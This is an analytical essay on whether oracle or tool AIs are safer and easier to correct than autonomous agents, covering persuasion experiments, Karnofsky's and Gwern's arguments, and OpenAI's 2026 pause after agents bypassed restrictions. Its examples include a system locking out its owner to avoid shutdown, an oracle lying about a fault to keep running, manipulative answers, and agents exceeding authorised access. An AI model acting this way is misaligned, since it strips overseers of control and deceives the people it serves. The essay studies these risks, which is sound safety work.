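The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average.

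In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems did all this by replying to one message at a time, so they were no more autonomous than a plain chatbot, although the participants hadn't asked anyone to change their minds.

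The researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, so the results don't establish what an oracle would do if people simply asked it questions. But the method that worked resembles ordinary answering. For the policy topics, the researchers told the systems to persuade by providing information, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. An oracle that gives long, informative answers may therefore shift opinions even if nobody intends it to.

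The effects faded, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid volunteers exchanging written messages with strangers. Friends, or people speaking face to face, might compete better with an AI, and few people outside a study would spend 14 minutes reading arguments from a stranger.

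### Shorter answers

Since so much of the effect came from the amount of information, limiting the length of answers might help. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it used around 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, no longer more so.

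Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". They warn that several short answers can add up to a dangerous message, so the oracle should care only about its next answer, and people should check and reward that answer before asking for another.

Such an oracle could hardly persuade anyone to do anything. But Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking it questions whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely, and the question about the bank is one of these. If the newspaper asks whether the bank will fail and prints the answer "yes", the depositors will run on the bank just as they did when the answer was 0.99.

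## What answering only on request gains and costs

An oracle's one-word answer can start a bank run, but an oracle that can only answer has few ways to stop people from switching it off afterwards. This is roughly the advantage Harth saw in oracles. In a 2020 comment, he wrote that corrigibility for an oracle seems to reduce to not trying to influence the user's behaviour through its answers. He also argued that the most powerful future systems should be non-autonomous, because this seemed much safer without much loss of performance.

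### Accepting correction and shutdown

A corrigible system lets people correct it, change its goals or switch it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate them to prevent this. Corrigibility is difficult because many goals give a system a reason to resist. Suppose a trading system has the goal of maximising profit and expects to earn $1,000 tomorrow if it is still running, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight. If it can lock her out for $10, doing so raises its expected profit from $500 to $990, and its goal gives no weight to her decision.

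Harth didn't spell out why an oracle would be easier to correct, but his reasoning was probably something like this:

1. A system can resist correction only through its outputs.
2. An oracle's only outputs are answers.
3. Answers can prevent correction only by influencing what people do.
4. Therefore an oracle that doesn't try to influence people through its answers doesn't resist correction.

The second premise concerns which channels the system has, not when it uses them. The shop owner's record-tidying system also waits for a request, but it could change her password while working on one. A program that can only display text can't do that, even if it displays text without being asked. So most of the reduction comes from the oracle's lack of tools, although Harth contrasted oracles with autonomous agents. The third premise also holds only if a person reads the answers, so it fails if a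 program passes them straight to a machine, as in the corridor.

A system that waits for queries stops after each answer. While no query is pending, it can't produce any output, so it can't act then to prevent a shutdown. People can also stop it by asking nothing more. An autonomous system carries on unless somebody intervenes, which is a problem if its owner is asleep or hasn't noticed a fault. Waiting for queries helps less as tasks get longer, because the next stopping point may be hours away.

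Waiting for a question can also put a person between the answer and the action, but only if the person who asks also decides what to do with the answer. The oracle in the corridor answered only when queried, but nobody checked its answers before the cart moved.

Neither of these advantages removes a motive to resist, because that motive depends on the system's goals. An oracle that would give a wrong answer to get more queries also has a reason to keep itself running, so it might tell its operators that a serious fault is harmless. Answering only when asked limits how often it can mislead them, but once may be enough.

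Harth's condition is too broad as he phrased it, because useful answers nearly always influence behaviour. Someone who asks for the quickest route will probably take it. Corrigibility depends on a narrower condition, that the system does not select its answers for their effect on people, especially on whether people correct it. Byrnes's non-consequentialist oracle was an attempt to rule out such selection. An oracle that meets the narrower condition could be corrigible and still do harm, for example by starting a bank run with an honest forecast.

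Answering only on request can even make a system harder to correct. Some accounts of corrigibility require a system to help people find its faults. Suppose an oracle that answers medical questions discovers, while checking its stored data, that one of its dosage tables is corrupt. It can't warn anyone until the next query, and perhaps not even then if the query is about something else. A system that could also raise an alarm would be safer here, but Harth's criterion would classify it as autonomous.

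### Showing a plan or carrying it out

Harth's second claim belongs to a debate that began in 2012, when Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, the AI-risk organisation where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His argument, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, describes each as a program with two steps. The first step is the same for both. In mathematical notation, it finds

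A* = the action A that maximises U(f(A, D)),

where D is the existing data, f predicts the outcome of an action, and U scores the outcome according to what the user asked for. In the second step, an agent carries out A*. A tool displays A*, its likely consequences and other actions that score well.

A forum post on the same distinction, *Tools versus agents*, gives the hypothetical example of someone asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. If the AI is a tool, the user can look at both plans and reject the first, whereas an agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher.

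Karnofsky thought that a tool would be far safer than an agent because nothing happens until a person acts on the tool's plan, and because the tool has no overarching goal that would give it a reason to mislead anyone. Neither reason depends on whether the system waits to be asked, since his agent could wait for a command before each action and his tool could display new plans continuously.

Karnofsky also addressed the objection that a tool might need more information to score its options well, and that gathering information is itself an action. He replied that the tool would treat its data, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool could display a proposal for collecting some, and people could review such proposals less closely once they had seen that the process worked.

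Yudkowsky replied the same year, and one of his main objections concerned the display step. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the answer would be a search tree with billions of move sequences. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The tool's designers could require plans that people understand, but then the program would have to model the user and select explanations for their effect on the user's beliefs, which would make the display step goal-directed.

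This is a strong reply to Karnofsky's point about goals. It is weaker against his point about tool access, because the user can still refuse to carry out a plan she doesn't understand, though she then loses any benefit it would have brought. People may not refuse often enough. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that the more users trust a tool, the less they will check it, and cites Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out an important downside.

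Yudkowsky also argued that a program searching for A* can't score every possible plan, so it needs clever ways to find good ones. His example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in at most 20. To outperform people on problems like this, a planner would have to do original research and write its own code. Its internal workings would then be much more like an agent's than the Google Maps comparison suggests, even if its only output were a list of moves.

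Yudkowsky also denied that software normally works by making suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without anyone requesting or approving each change. This shows that acting unasked is often useful, but these tasks are narrow and their effects are well understood, so the examples are weak evidence about how to run a very capable general system.

Tools may still be safer than agents. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one critic explicitly declined to rule this out, but argued that designing a safe tool isn't much easier than designing a safe agent, even though a tool sounds safer in English.

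Karnofsky later became more worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had assumed experts had strong reasons for not being concerned, and that the distinction between tools and agents had seemed likely to be one of them. He gave up this assumption after getting to know researchers in the field better. This change of mind about the experts doesn't imply that he came to see tools and agents as equally dangerous.

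A more recent forum post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, returns to Karnofsky's claim that people should picture general AI as a tool by default. Chatbots fit the claim fairly well. They answer questions on almost any subject, and the software that turns a model's outputs into actions is a separate program that developers can leave out. But Karnofsky also expected a tool's reasoning to be transparent, and nobody can yet follow most of what a large language model computes.

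### Why people may choose agents anyway

Even if tool AIs are safer, people may not want them. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools because agents are worth more and will be more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person's share of the total time is f, and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

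1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

Gwern gives the example of a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. If the software becomes ten times as fast, the whole system becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement to the software can make it more than twice as fast. A competitor who removes the overseer does not have this limit.

People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where players may use computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves and had the program check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

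A system administrator in the 2012 discussion described the same thing happening in office software. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

The economic argument is mainly about tool access and approvals. Whether a system acts without being asked matters to the argument only when the system has to respond to events before anyone could ask it to, as in trading. A chess program, for example, could choose every move without a person's help and still wait for someone to start the game.

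Gwern argues that choosing actions also helps a system learn and compute. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 candidates, and knows that the highest dose works and that every dose above an effective one works too. If it plans all its tests in advance, it needs 1,023 to be certain of the answer. If it chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs only ten.

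Gwern lists many similar cases from statistics and machine learning. Researchers can stop a clinical trial early when the results are clear, and a neural network can spend more computation on the relevant parts of its input. Even a little choice can help a lot. If people join the shorter of two randomly selected queues instead of a single random one, the longest expected delay falls sharply. Adding a third queue to the choice helps much less.

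Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, and an agent's additional abilities let it make mistakes that a tool can't.

This second argument is about goals and tool access. The laboratory's program has to choose informative tests, and something has to carry them out, but all of this can happen in response to one request. Under Karnofsky's scheme, the program would propose each test and a person would approve it. Ten approvals hardly matter if each test takes a week, but they would be a nuisance in a one-minute web search. Scientist AI is partly a bet that a system can be very capable without pursuing goals, so Gwern's argument challenges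 Bengio's team more directly than it challenges Harth. Harth had already accepted that tool AI alone probably wouldn't be enough, and he wanted powerful systems to wait for a query whether or not they had goals.

### The price of waiting

How much performance waiting costs depends on how much a system may do per request. Suppose each action takes t seconds, a person takes h seconds to look at the results and make the next request, and each request allows k actions. The average time per action is then

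t + h/k.

In the table, h is 60 seconds. The office assistant takes 2 seconds per action, and the trading program takes a thousandth of a second. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example of goal loss, that each action has a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake.

| Actions per request | Office assistant, time per action | Trading program, time per action | Chance of an irreversible mistake before the next request |
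|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 s | 60 s | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8 s | 6 s | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6 s | 0.6 s | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.06 s | 0.06 s | 63% |

With 100 actions per request, the office assistant is only 30% slower than if it never waited. The trading program is about 600 times slower, which would ruin it in a fast market. Harth's claim that waiting loses little is therefore plausible for slow work and false for some fast work.

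The table also shows a problem for the safety half of the claim, because when k is large enough that waiting barely slows the system, a person has few chances to step in. At 1,000 actions per request, the office assistant loses only 3% of its speed, but an irreversible mistake before the next request is more likely than not. Even frequent stops help only if the person notices when something is going wrong.

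The calculation applies only when somebody is available to make the next request. If the owner goes to bed and the assistant finishes its 100 actions, it does nothing for the next eight hours. A timer would avoid this, so people who want work done overnight have a good reason to use one. They could also make a longer request before going to bed. That gets the same work done without making the system autonomous, but it removes the same stopping points as a timer.

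### The case for stopping at oracles

Byrnes accepted that agents would be more useful, but he didn't think this was a reason to give up on oracles. His *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* replied to the coordination argument that a safe oracle would not help because everybody would have to agree not to build agents, and the incentives to break the agreement would be too strong. He assumed for the sake of argument that researchers already knew how to build a capable oracle that gives honest, non-manipulative answers.

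He first pointed out that people could ask an oracle how to build a more powerful one, make the changes themselves and repeat the process. They could also ask it how to design a safe agent. This answers part of Gwern's argument about intelligence, though the process would be slow if people checked every change. A commenter doubted that the process was needed, since an oracle that could give such advice would already be very powerful.

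His main reply was that every safe design has the same coordination problem. An agent that limits its own impact will achieve less than one that doesn't, so someone will always have an incentive to remove the limit. If people have to agree to stop somewhere, they could stop once they have oracles, which could already help them develop technology and think more clearly about their decisions.

Byrnes then argued that stopping there would make the agreement easier to keep. A rogue employee could presumably take a safe agent and delete the code that makes it ask for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, though he conceded that the barrier was probably not very high. For language models, it can apparently be very low, since a short program that carries out the model's requests is often enough to make one an agent. A developer can still control who has access to the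 model, but this does more to stop outsiders from adding such a program than to stop employees.

He also wanted a rule that outside auditors could check, and proposed that AI systems with general intelligence be allowed to do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". Robots and other automated systems with narrow abilities would be exempt. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, would let systems use tools but would not let them write and run code without limits. Byrnes thought that rules about how much an agent may do would inevitably be blurry.

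A commenter objected that even his rule isn't sharp, because a running computer also changes the voltages in its transistors and the electromagnetic field around its monitor. Listing the outputs that matter can deal with this, as it did with the warm calculator. A bigger problem is that people might copy whatever appears on the screen into other machines, so, as another participant warned, keeping humans technically in the loop may make little difference in practice.

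The exemption for narrow systems also causes trouble. The same participant described a company that has gained a lot by upgrading its automated systems step by step. If a regulator forbids the next upgrade because it would make the system general, the company will argue that the system is still narrow, particularly if its competitors are upgrading too. Byrnes agreed that his argument was moot if coordination was impossible. Someone else suggested controlling access to computer chips, because only a few places make them and large computing centres use a lot of electricity, but admitted that this could backfire if unused hardware built up and then allowed sudden progress.

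Byrnes's rule restricts a system's access to tools but lets it produce output without being asked. It would allow a system to constantly display unrequested advice, but not to send a single email on request. The argument that every safe design needs coordination still seems sound, but his hope for a technological barrier looks weaker now that developers routinely add tools to language models.

### Coding agents and OpenAI's pause

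Developers have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted, at least in programming, where assistants that edit files and run tests are now common. Anthropic also found that experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically more often than beginners do, which fits his economic argument. But this finding doesn't show what started the sessions, so it is evidence about tool access and approvals, not about whether the system starts work without being asked.

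AI agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions in 2026. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its own agents, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. After an incident in a training run on 20 September, OpenAI temporarily gave up some of the performance that tools provide. It paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in development in three months.

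For models already in use, the restriction applied to tools. OpenAI's wording didn't cover inference without tools, so these models could in principle keep answering questions. The restriction resembles Byrnes's rule more than Harth's because it limits what a model can reach rather than when it produces outputs.

A rule against acting unasked would not have prevented the September incident. The agent was working on a task that the training run had set, so by Harth's criterion its query was still pending and its outputs didn't count as unasked. The stricter version of the criterion, which requires each output to be of a kind the query requested, might have counted the behaviour as a violation, but OpenAI would still have needed a way to enforce it.

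The pause was short. Singh reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, with additional safeguards and no internet access during frontier-model training. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.
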